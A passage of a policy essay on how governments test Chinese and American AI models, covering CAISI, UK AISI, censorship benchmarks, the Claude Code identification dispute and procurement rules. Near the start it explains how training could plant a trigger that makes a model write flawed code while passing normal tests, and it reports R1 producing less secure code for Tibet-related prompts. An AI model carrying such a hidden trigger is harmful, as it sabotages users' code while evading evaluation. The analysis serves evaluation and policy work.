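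Hartford's main criticism was that the 2025 report contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. NIST's announcement lists none of these among its findings. The weaknesses the report measured are not evidence that DeepSeek planted anything, but they still matter, because a model that obeys instructions in a stranger's email is dangerous even if its developer is honest.

Hartford went further and argued that the weights were harmless. He invited readers to run the model at home, monitor their network and see that it sent nothing. This test would be good evidence that the weights do not transmit data by themselves, but it would not detect a model that writes security flaws into programs for certain customers, because those customers would install the flawed programs themselves. Hartford makes models without safeguards. He was open about his sympathies and described his conclusions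 about NIST's motives as opinion.

A developer could use ordinary training to plant a hidden weakness in a model. The training examples would show the model writing flawed code whenever a request contained a trigger, such as a company's name, a date or a meaningless string of letters, and sound code otherwise. The model would then do well on normal tests. If the trigger were a random string of eight lowercase letters, there would be 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities, and a tester who tried a million of them would have roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding it.

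The value of a clean result depends on how likely the test was to find a backdoor if one existed. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that a model has a backdoor, and the test would detect it with probability d. If the test finds nothing, and never raises false alarms, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If an official starts with a 5% probability that a model has a backdoor, a clean result from a test that would catch nine backdoors in ten lowers that probability to about 0.5%. A clean result from a test that would catch one in ten lowers it only to about 4.5%. Nobody knows what share of backdoors a test would catch when the trigger could be anything, but for random prompting it is probably very small. A clean result would then barely change the official's estimate, whether the model is Chinese or American.

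Testers who have a model's open weights avoid the British inspectors' problem of confirming that the software in use was built from the source code they had reviewed. But weights are not readable source code, so testers cannot look for a trigger by reading them.

### Worse code for Tibet

The American security company CrowdStrike found behaviour of this general type in DeepSeek-R1 by guessing the triggers. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of the customer. They sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. The descriptions had nothing to do with the programming, so they should not have affected the code's security.

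R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description. A Western open model did so 16% of the time, according to Lawfare, so R1 was competitive under normal conditions. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

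Each variation produced 250 answers, so the rate for Tibet amounts to 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 without the description. With 121 variations, chance will have raised some of the highest rates. The effect appeared with several subjects that are sensitive in China, which is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone. A second AI model judged the answers, and in a sample of 85 it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether code was vulnerable. That is good enough to detect a pattern but leaves some doubt about the exact rates.

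CrowdStrike did not know the cause but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Its researchers suggested that political training might have led R1 to associate certain names with bad things, accidentally making its code worse. A Tibetan organisation would get worse code whether or not the effect was deliberate. But the result is not evidence of sabotage, just as Huawei's bad code was not evidence that the Chinese state had ordered it.

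CrowdStrike's researchers chose politically sensitive names because they expected those to matter, so they would probably have missed a meaningless trigger. They ran the raw weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have caused the effect. CrowdStrike did not name the Western models in its published comparison, so outsiders can repeat the tests on R1 but cannot check the comparison directly.

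### China's warnings about American software

In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned about relay services, which give users in China access to American models such as Claude and GPT. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that the ministry was concerned about leaked data and unauthorised transfers abroad. The danger is plausible because a relay service may be able to read or keep the requests it passes on. But the danger comes from the relay service and from sending data abroad, and is not evidence of a flaw in the models.

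On 8 July, a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry published a warning that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a "security backdoor" (Asokan, 2026, *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code*). Allegations had appeared in the technology press the week before. An automatically written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), describes the alleged mechanism as disguised code that identified users in China, or users of Chinese intermediaries, and added information about their computers to requests sent to the model.

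Anthropic called the mechanism a measure against abuse, AFP (2026) reported. The company bars users in China, but some gain access through intermediaries. An Anthropic employee said the code was part of an experiment that began in March, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic had also accused entities affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, in nearly 28.8 million exchanges, to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models. That gave Anthropic a good reason to look for disguised users, but not necessarily to hide the method from every customer.

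The evidence of hidden behaviour in Claude Code is in one respect better than the evidence NIST's announcement offered about DeepSeek's models. The Chinese alert named particular versions, and Anthropic acknowledged the mechanism. Engineers could also examine the mechanism because Claude Code, unlike a model's weights, is an ordinary program that runs on the user's computer.

The word "backdoor" suggests more than this evidence supports. Many customers would take it to mean that an outsider can take control of their computer. Secretly identifying users and reporting on their computers is different, though it is still a serious privacy problem, particularly for someone who has reason to fear exposure. The Chinese warning does not show that Anthropic used the mechanism to spy for the American government, but the mechanism may still have been harmful, despite the company's explanation.

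The finding also concerns the tool, not the Claude model behind it, so it is not evidence that Claude's weights contain hidden behaviour. Similarly, a privacy problem in DeepSeek's app would not be evidence of hidden behaviour in DeepSeek's weights. China's regulator has an interest in steering developers towards Chinese products, and Alibaba, which told its employees to stop using Claude Code from 10 July, sells AI models itself. These interests are a reason to check the claim, but customers need not rely on the regulator alone, given Anthropic's acknowledgement.

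According to Bork in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*, Anthropic has since removed the mechanism. Customers can check whether a new version still contains the old code, but they would have to repeat the check for every later update.

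## Political content as a security criterion

In its 2025 announcement on DeepSeek, NIST listed political content among the models' shortcomings, along with vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaks, and warned that censorship might endanger American national security. China also treats political content as a security matter, and its rules on that content help determine whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

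### China's conditions for public release

China's 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China's algorithm and model registries.

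The practical details are in a technical standard, whose current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks in a model's answers. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

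Whoever assesses the service, which may be the company itself, prepares three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

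A developer cannot reach the 90% mark just by putting a filter in front of the model, because the standard measures the model's output before any further processing. The developer has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers, and anyone who downloads the weights gets a model trained this way.

A chatbot also cannot pass by declining to discuss China, because it must answer questions about the country's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Its answers must not harm the national image, so repeating the official account is the safest approach.

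The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again, so a good score may partly reflect practice. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and both companies' services are tested under it. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

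### CAISI's narrative test

American officials were testing Chinese models for political content before CAISI published anything about it. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a government memo saying that the State and Commerce Departments asked models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. According to the memo, they found more signs of censorship in newer versions. Later that month, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for research on how closely Chinese models align with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 25* notes that the plan placed this task under a heading about free speech and American values.

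For its DeepSeek comparison, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI later defined a model's score as the average percentage of CCP talking points that its answers agree with. If a question had five talking points, an answer that agreed with one of them would score 20%.

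NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The gap was therefore about twofold in English and at least fourfold in Chinese, so the headline figure overstates the concern for Americans who use V3.1 only in English.

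The phrase "inaccurate and misleading" also combines two kinds of judgement. A grader can check whether an answer denies a documented event, but whether a true statement is misleading depends on what the grader thinks it should have included.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

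CAISI had added questions and talking points to its test since the DeepSeek report, and it warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% therefore do not show that Kimi was twice as compliant. A model that scored 12% on the old questions and 40% on an equal number of new, more sensitive ones would have a combined score of 26% without having changed. Models can be ranked only by scores from the same version of the test, such as those of Kimi and R1-0528 in the later one.

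CAISI called the results "censorship", but a model that refuses to answer doesn't repeat any talking points. Unless the graders treated refusals separately, a model that refused to discuss Tiananmen could score better than one whose account partly followed the official version.

CAISI left the political content test out of its later assessments. None of the nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro concerned political content. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covered capabilities, hijacking and safeguards, and its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 covered cyber tasks.

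Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the CCP, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, argued that this left a critical gap, and asked whether CAISI would test future models for them. The Action Plan, which Khanna quoted, leaves CAISI some discretion because it calls for publication only "as appropriate". CAISI could be testing models without publishing the results, but the public would still have no official figures on whether V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 repeats more talking points than the models they replaced.

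### Neutrality rules for American purchases

The US government also has rules on the political content of the models it buys, including American ones. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires truth-seeking, meaning accurate answers that admit uncertainty. It also requires ideological neutrality, meaning developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

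In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts for language models must include both principles, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Every vendor must supply basic documents, such as its rules for acceptable use and a summary of the model's training and test results. An agency may also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May on applying these rules to its own purchases.

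The American rules are much narrower than China's. They cover government purchases, exempt national security systems, set no pass mark, and lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Agencies mostly judge a model from the vendor's documents, so a slanted model might do well if its vendor describes it carefully.

The rules also leave a gap for Chinese models. An agency that downloads GLM-5.2 under a free licence does not have to apply the contract requirements, though Vought told agencies to check such models before using them. If the agency buys the same model through a cloud company, the requirements apply, but the cloud company may know little about how Z.ai trained it.

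### The case for treating persuasion as a security harm

Those who regard slanted answers as a security problem argue that a hostile government can use a popular model to influence another country's citizens without their noticing. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, took this view and accused DeepSeek of covertly manipulating information as Chinese law requires.

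The argument's first premise is that the slant exists, and the evidence for this is good. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that R1-0528 consistently gave template answers in official language on sensitive subjects. The slant can also appear in answers to questions that are not about China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes an experiment with questions about other countries' human rights, opposition movements and minorities. Kimi switched to CCP messages in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

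The influence must also be covert. China publishes its content rules, but an individual answer usually carries no warning, and users may not know that a chatbot runs on a Chinese model. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives this way without knowing their source. A label naming the underlying model would remove some of this secrecy at little cost.

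The answers must also change what people believe, and testing the model alone cannot show whether they do. Researchers would have to give slanted answers to some people and neutral ones to others, then compare their opinions. The effect may be small if people rarely ask a chatbot about Chinese politics, or if they read other accounts too. It could still be large over many years and many millions of users. American officials have expressed this fear, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026).

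Persuasion is not necessarily a security harm, even when it succeeds. Foreign newspapers and broadcasters try to change opinions every day, and democracies usually let them. The case for treating a model differently is strongest when people rely on it to make a decision and cannot tell that its answers are slanted. Albergotti reports that financial companies worry about how a model based on Chinese weights would describe risks in China's property market. A bank misled about those risks could lose money even if nobody's political opinions changed.

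CrowdStrike's finding that R1 wrote worse code for Tibetan customers is another such case. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, used it to argue that Chinese models act on the party line as well as repeat it. That goes further than CrowdStrike, which thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. But the example shows that political training may damage ordinary security, and an evaluator can measure the damage by counting flaws in the code, without deciding any political question.

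Finally, the slant must survive whatever developers do to the model. CTGT, an American AI company, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the censorship did not carry over. One of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model derived from it acknowledged the camps. The Swedish agency, however, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. Both findings may be correct, because CTGT trained a separate model instead of modifying DeepSeek's weights. CTGT also tested only one pair of models.

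In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) altered the models more directly, by locating an internal pattern that separated politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones and removing it while the model was answering. Three of the four models then gave accurate answers. The fourth invented historical events 72% of the time, so removing censorship does not guarantee accuracy.

The argument therefore justifies warning users and testing models for sensitive uses. It gives much weaker support for banning a model for everyone, because there is no evidence that slanted answers change opinions on a national scale.

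### Each state's own truth

The main objection to political tests is that each state will certify its own view of the truth. An honest answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could count against a model in China, while the official Chinese account would count against it in CAISI's test. A developer can fix a security flaw for every customer at once, but its model would have to give Chinese and American users different answers to pass both political tests.

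CAISI's test was also one-sided, because it scored both American and Chinese models only on Chinese talking points. A Chinese institute could ask about American wars, count the answers that followed the US government's account, and announce that American models echoed several times as many American narratives as Chinese models did. Neither test would detect a slant that came from a company's owner. In July 2025, after changes to the model, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok posted content endorsing Hitler, as Profit notes, but such posts would not affect a model's score on CCP narratives.

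Some political answers are less defensible than others, despite this objection. An answer that denies the detention of Uyghurs contradicts extensive evidence, which an evaluator can cite for others to check. The American memo also counted support for Beijing's territorial claims in the South China Sea as alignment, but that example mixes law, history and political loyalty, and a government that is a party to the wider dispute is a poor judge of neutrality. CAISI could have reduced this problem by publishing separate scores for factual denials and contested opinions.

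### Measures that both sides could accept

A test acceptable to both governments would have to measure something they can agree on even if they disagree about history. Refusals are the simplest candidate, since graders in Beijing and Washington should usually agree on whether a model declined to answer, and China's standard already counts them.

A model can stop refusing and become more slanted. In one family of models, Frank found that refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while steering towards official narratives rose to the top of his scale. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that non-compliant responses made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, and that counting only explicit refusals would have understated non-compliance in Chinese.

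A better test compares how a model answers similar questions about different countries. Frank paired 32 questions on subjects sensitive in China with Western parallels. For example, he matched Tiananmen with Kent State University, where American soldiers shot protesting students in 1970, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. If a model discusses one event freely and avoids the other, graders can record the difference without deciding what happened in either case. Vought's memo also mentions paired questions as a way to test for bias.

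The choice of pairs is still political, because no two events match exactly. China and the United States could each write half of them. They would also need many pairs. In an early trial with eight questions per group, many models appeared to treat China differently, but most of these effects disappeared when Frank used 32 per group.

Comparing languages adds another check. If a model says in English that soldiers killed protesters and in Chinese that nothing happened, at least one answer is wrong, and a grader does not have to say which. Some differences are innocent, since a model may simply be less capable in Chinese. Combining the two comparisons can help to separate that from political evasion. Let C be the percentage of questions about China that a model evades and F the percentage for the matched foreign questions. The extra evasion about China when users write in Chinese is

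(C − F in Chinese) − (C − F in English)

If a model evaded 30% of the China questions and 10% of the others in Chinese, the gap would be 20 percentage points. If it evaded 12% and 8% in English, the gap would be 4 points, and the result would be the difference between the two gaps, 16 points. General weakness in Chinese should affect both kinds of question and so largely cancel out.

A developer could reduce this figure to zero by making the English answers as evasive as the Chinese ones. Evaluators should therefore publish all four percentages as well as the result. They also need reliable graders. Frank found that AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. CTGT used judges from four companies, which guards against one company's quirks, but all four companies were American. People from both countries could grade a shared sample, and the evaluators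 could publish the answers so others could examine the disputed ones.

The two governments might agree on these measurements but would struggle to agree on a pass mark, because China's rules require a model to refuse some questions that an American evaluator would want it to answer. Buyers in either country would still benefit from a published description of what each model refuses and in which languages, and neither government would have to endorse the other's account of history.

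## Who controls the evaluator and what it may publish

Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI's scientists stopped testing Chinese models for political content or whether officials stopped them from publishing the results. To know how far to trust an evaluator, a reader has to know who controls it. An evaluator is independent to the extent that people with a stake in its results cannot influence its work, and they can do so in five ways:

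- **Appointment:** choosing and dismissing its head.
- **Budget:** deciding how much money it gets.
- **Choice of tests:** deciding which models it examines, for what, and against which reference models.
- **Publication:** deciding whether its findings come out.
- **Announcement:** writing the headline and summary, which are all that most people read.

An evaluator can also be independent of one party but not of another. Huawei paid for the British centre that examined its equipment, but the British government, not Huawei, could control the centre. Similarly, CAISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't need to please the companies it tests, but it answers to politicians who want American companies to outcompete foreign ones.

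### Appointment and budget

The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025, according to NIST. Congress has never written its duties into law, so the administration can change its name, leadership and purpose without a vote in Congress. President Trump changed its purpose in July 2025 by directing it, in his AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models.

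In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in court with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Officials could reasonably have worried about a former Anthropic employee testing Anthropic's competitors, but they knew where Burns had worked when they chose him. The next head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Representative Ro Khanna's August letter, from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, cites press reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. These departures give a new head good reason to avoid annoying the White House, though they don't show that anyone altered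 a test result.

CAISI has about $15 million this year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. A House bill would raise its funding to $20 million and write its current duties into law. Having those duties in law would make the centre harder to repurpose, though the government would still choose its head.

Trump's "Super Intelligence" (SI) order changed the terminology in the centre's scientific work as well as its name. NIST is now seeking comments on draft guidance called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The change does not affect any measurement, but it shows how closely the president can control even the wording of technical documents.

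### Choice of tests and announcement

CAISI needs a developer's agreement to test an American model before release, and no law requires companies to agree. It can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission. This difference partly explains why its reports concern Chinese models, since an American company that disliked a report could refuse access next time. CAISI could still review released American models without an agreement, because it can buy access like any other customer. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page section about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the department gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

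Officials outside the laboratory have also shaped how CAISI's results reached the public. In 2025, Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates" and said that the DeepSeek report was clear about this. MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, reported his statement alongside the report's disclaimers, which called the results preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations", and said that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". NIST often attaches such disclaimers to work on commercial products, so they do not prove that the scientists disagreed with Lutnick. Still, his announcement would have left readers far more certain than the report would.

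Later announcements have been more restrained. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has a neutral title and no statement from a minister. It describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released and calls the model's security results mixed.

### Testing before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a process for the government to examine powerful models before their release. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

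The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, who use their early access to protect critical infrastructure such as power networks. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

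The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies need only consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that a May draft left the Secretary out of that consultation. The draft also allowed 90 days' access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

The order therefore gave the NSA work that CAISI was already partly doing. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, which it can in principle publish, while classified benchmarks are secret. A model that is good at finding flaws could also help the NSA break into foreign systems. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public has not seen the limits officials agreed with the companies.

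The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the tests or a starting date. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It had also asked for records on the trusted partners and on the framework's legal authority. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the organisation's view that officials were choosing, without any legal basis, which companies could release products. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*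 reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (60 pages in all), despite a September agreement with the organisation.

The government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Officials cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. The last exemption mostly protects advice and drafts that precede a decision, so it fits the May draft of the executive order, also on the list, better than a framework that the White House has called final.

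Critics on the left and right doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar argument about the order in June, after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model. The framework's text could help settle the matter if it explained what happens to a company that declines to take part.

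### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause came amid concern that criminals might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing and share its findings within the government.

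Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted the security concerns but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help all researchers, an argument that applies equally to reports on American models. But he also praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". An official persuaded only by the second argument would publish the reports on Chinese models and withhold the others.

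Reports on Chinese models soon reappeared. NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, with a full report of 21 pages, a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI on 23 July, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI's publications showed nothing since June devoted to an American model. American models appeared only for comparison, as when UK AISI and CAISI gave an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" on a simulated attack.

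The imbalance predates the June order, however. The same list includes no assessment devoted to an American model between June 2025 and June 2026 either. The closest item describes the centre's collaboration with American developers. Before June 2025, as the AI Safety Institute, the centre had published a joint pre-release test of an American model with its British counterpart. The record since June therefore fits two explanations equally well. Officials may have lifted the pause in July or kept it for American models only.

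In October the administration planned to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the officials who had restricted it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Transformer thought CAISI's findings had lacked influence over decisions, and the move could give them more. But it would also put senior evaluators under Cairncross, who had helped stop their reports.

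### What readers can infer

One-sided publication does not make the published results false. When CAISI gives a Chinese and an American model the same test, the gap it measures is equally accurate whether or not it publishes a separate report on the American model. CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese model, such as those on DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost.

Readers can conclude less from an evaluator's silence if it withholds some of its findings. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that a new American model has a serious flaw, and it knows that CAISI has tested the model. If CAISI would find and publish such a flaw four times out of five, its silence would reduce the probability to about 8%. If CAISI never publishes flaws in American models, the probability stays at 30%.

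One-sided publication would also mislead people who read every report, even if each report were accurate. If Chinese and American models each had ten serious flaws and CAISI found five in each group, the public would hear of five flaws in the Chinese models and perhaps none in the American ones. CAISI's individual measurements are therefore more trustworthy than any general impression its publications give of the two countries' models.

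### The case for secrecy

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some findings secret. If CAISI found a prompt that made a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing the prompt would help anyone trying to make one until the developer fixed the problem. Even publishing a score can do some harm, because criminals can use it to decide which model to try to misuse. Companies that share unreleased models also expect evaluators to protect their trade secrets, and may stop sharing the models if evaluators don't.

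The danger of misuse does not explain the pattern of publication very well. A developer can fix a closed model for all its users at once, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A published attack on GLM-5.2 would therefore remain useful longer than one on Claude. But attackers can study open weights themselves, so they may learn less from CAISI's reports on those models.

Evaluators can also publish results without publishing attacks. The Kimi K3 assessment gives success rates on hacking tasks and describes the simulated network in general terms, but it doesn't explain how to carry out the exploits. CAISI could report on a released American model in the same way, after giving the developer time to fix any problems found. The developer would also have fewer secrets to protect by then.

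Officials could keep the benchmark tasks private and still disclose who decides, how long a review lasts and what a company may dispute, since these details would be of little use to an attacker.

### The British institute

The public has learned more about weaknesses in American models from UK AISI than from CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately. The documents at least show that a government body outside the United States examined the models and found faults. But the companies publish these documents, so they strongly influence how much of UK AISI's findings appears and how serious the findings sound.

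UK AISI also publishes under its own name. When it estimated how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind, it compared open-weight models with closed ones. CAISI presented its results for the same model as a comparison between China and the United States. The British framing is useful to a buyer choosing how to run a model, and it does not present the result as a win for either country.

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and the British government has less at stake than the American government in competition between American and Chinese companies. The institute is still not independent of politicians or the intelligence services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. These links probably help its findings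 reach people who can act on them, but they also give the government more ways to influence its work.

Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers. It depends on developers' goodwill for early access to closed models, and the leading developers are mostly American. It could lose that access if it published a harsh report, but it can test Chinese open-weight models even if their developers object to its reports.

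## What should follow from a test result

CAISI and UK AISI can find that a model is easy to hijack, but others decide what to do about it. A government can publish the finding and let buyers decide whether to use the model. It can require good results before a model can be sold to its own agencies, or to anyone. It can also exclude models because of where they come from, regardless of test results.

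Serious debate over these options began in Washington after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, at a far lower price than comparable American models. Officials accused Moonshot of training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. They suggested restrictions ranging from warning letters to an emergency declaration limiting business involving Chinese models, according to *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in Just Security, an online journal on security and law.

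In response, 179 AI companies wrote to the administration on 27 July. They asked officials to let American developers keep using open models from anywhere in the world, with "proportionate safeguards", and avoided mentioning China. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined them later. Companies that build on free models want to keep them, but that motive does not explain every signature, because OpenAI and Google also sell models that compete with Kimi K3. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Those measures would also hurt some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

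### Publish and let buyers decide

Publishing results works well when buyers have different needs. A hospital that runs a model on isolated computers can ignore a warning about the developer's app, while a company that lets an agent read its email should care a great deal about hijacking. But buyers need the results before they build products on the model.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), therefore called on the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The deadline would apply to releases from at least seven developers, including both new model families and upgrades such as R1-0528. Each assessment would cover at least hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. When Remler wrote in June 2026, the department had published three assessments of Chinese models,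 all weeks or months late.

The delays were partly political. Remler, who used to work on AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalled in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

A week is a realistic deadline, since CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after the model's release. Three days would be riskier. When Japan's institute first tested GLM-5.3, it used unsuitable settings, and the model scored less than a tenth of what it later reached. An agency that had announced the first score would have struggled to retract it. It could label early results as preliminary, but Lutnick did not temper his announcement despite the disclaimers in CAISI's DeepSeek report.

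Governments can also use the publication of test results to advertise their own country's models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Even balanced publication works only if the people who read the results are the ones at risk. A company may accept an easily hijacked model because the customers whose data would leak never see the test results. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said that companies would "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". A criminal looking for a model that builds exploits will prefer one with a bad score for safeguards.

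### Set conditions for government purchase

A government can better protect its own data, without restricting anyone else, by buying only models that meet a standard. Remler's August article proposes a gradual route to such a standard. NIST would write testing guidelines, which it cannot make compulsory. Cloud companies would adopt them to satisfy demanding customers, and federal contracts would eventually require them. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive but unclassified information also began as guidance and later became a condition in defence contracts.

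The guidelines would fill a gap. Microsoft once announced that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate models that Microsoft does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models. In *Red Lines*, Remler wanted American hosts to publish their test results before offering a model, so that agencies and companies could compare providers.

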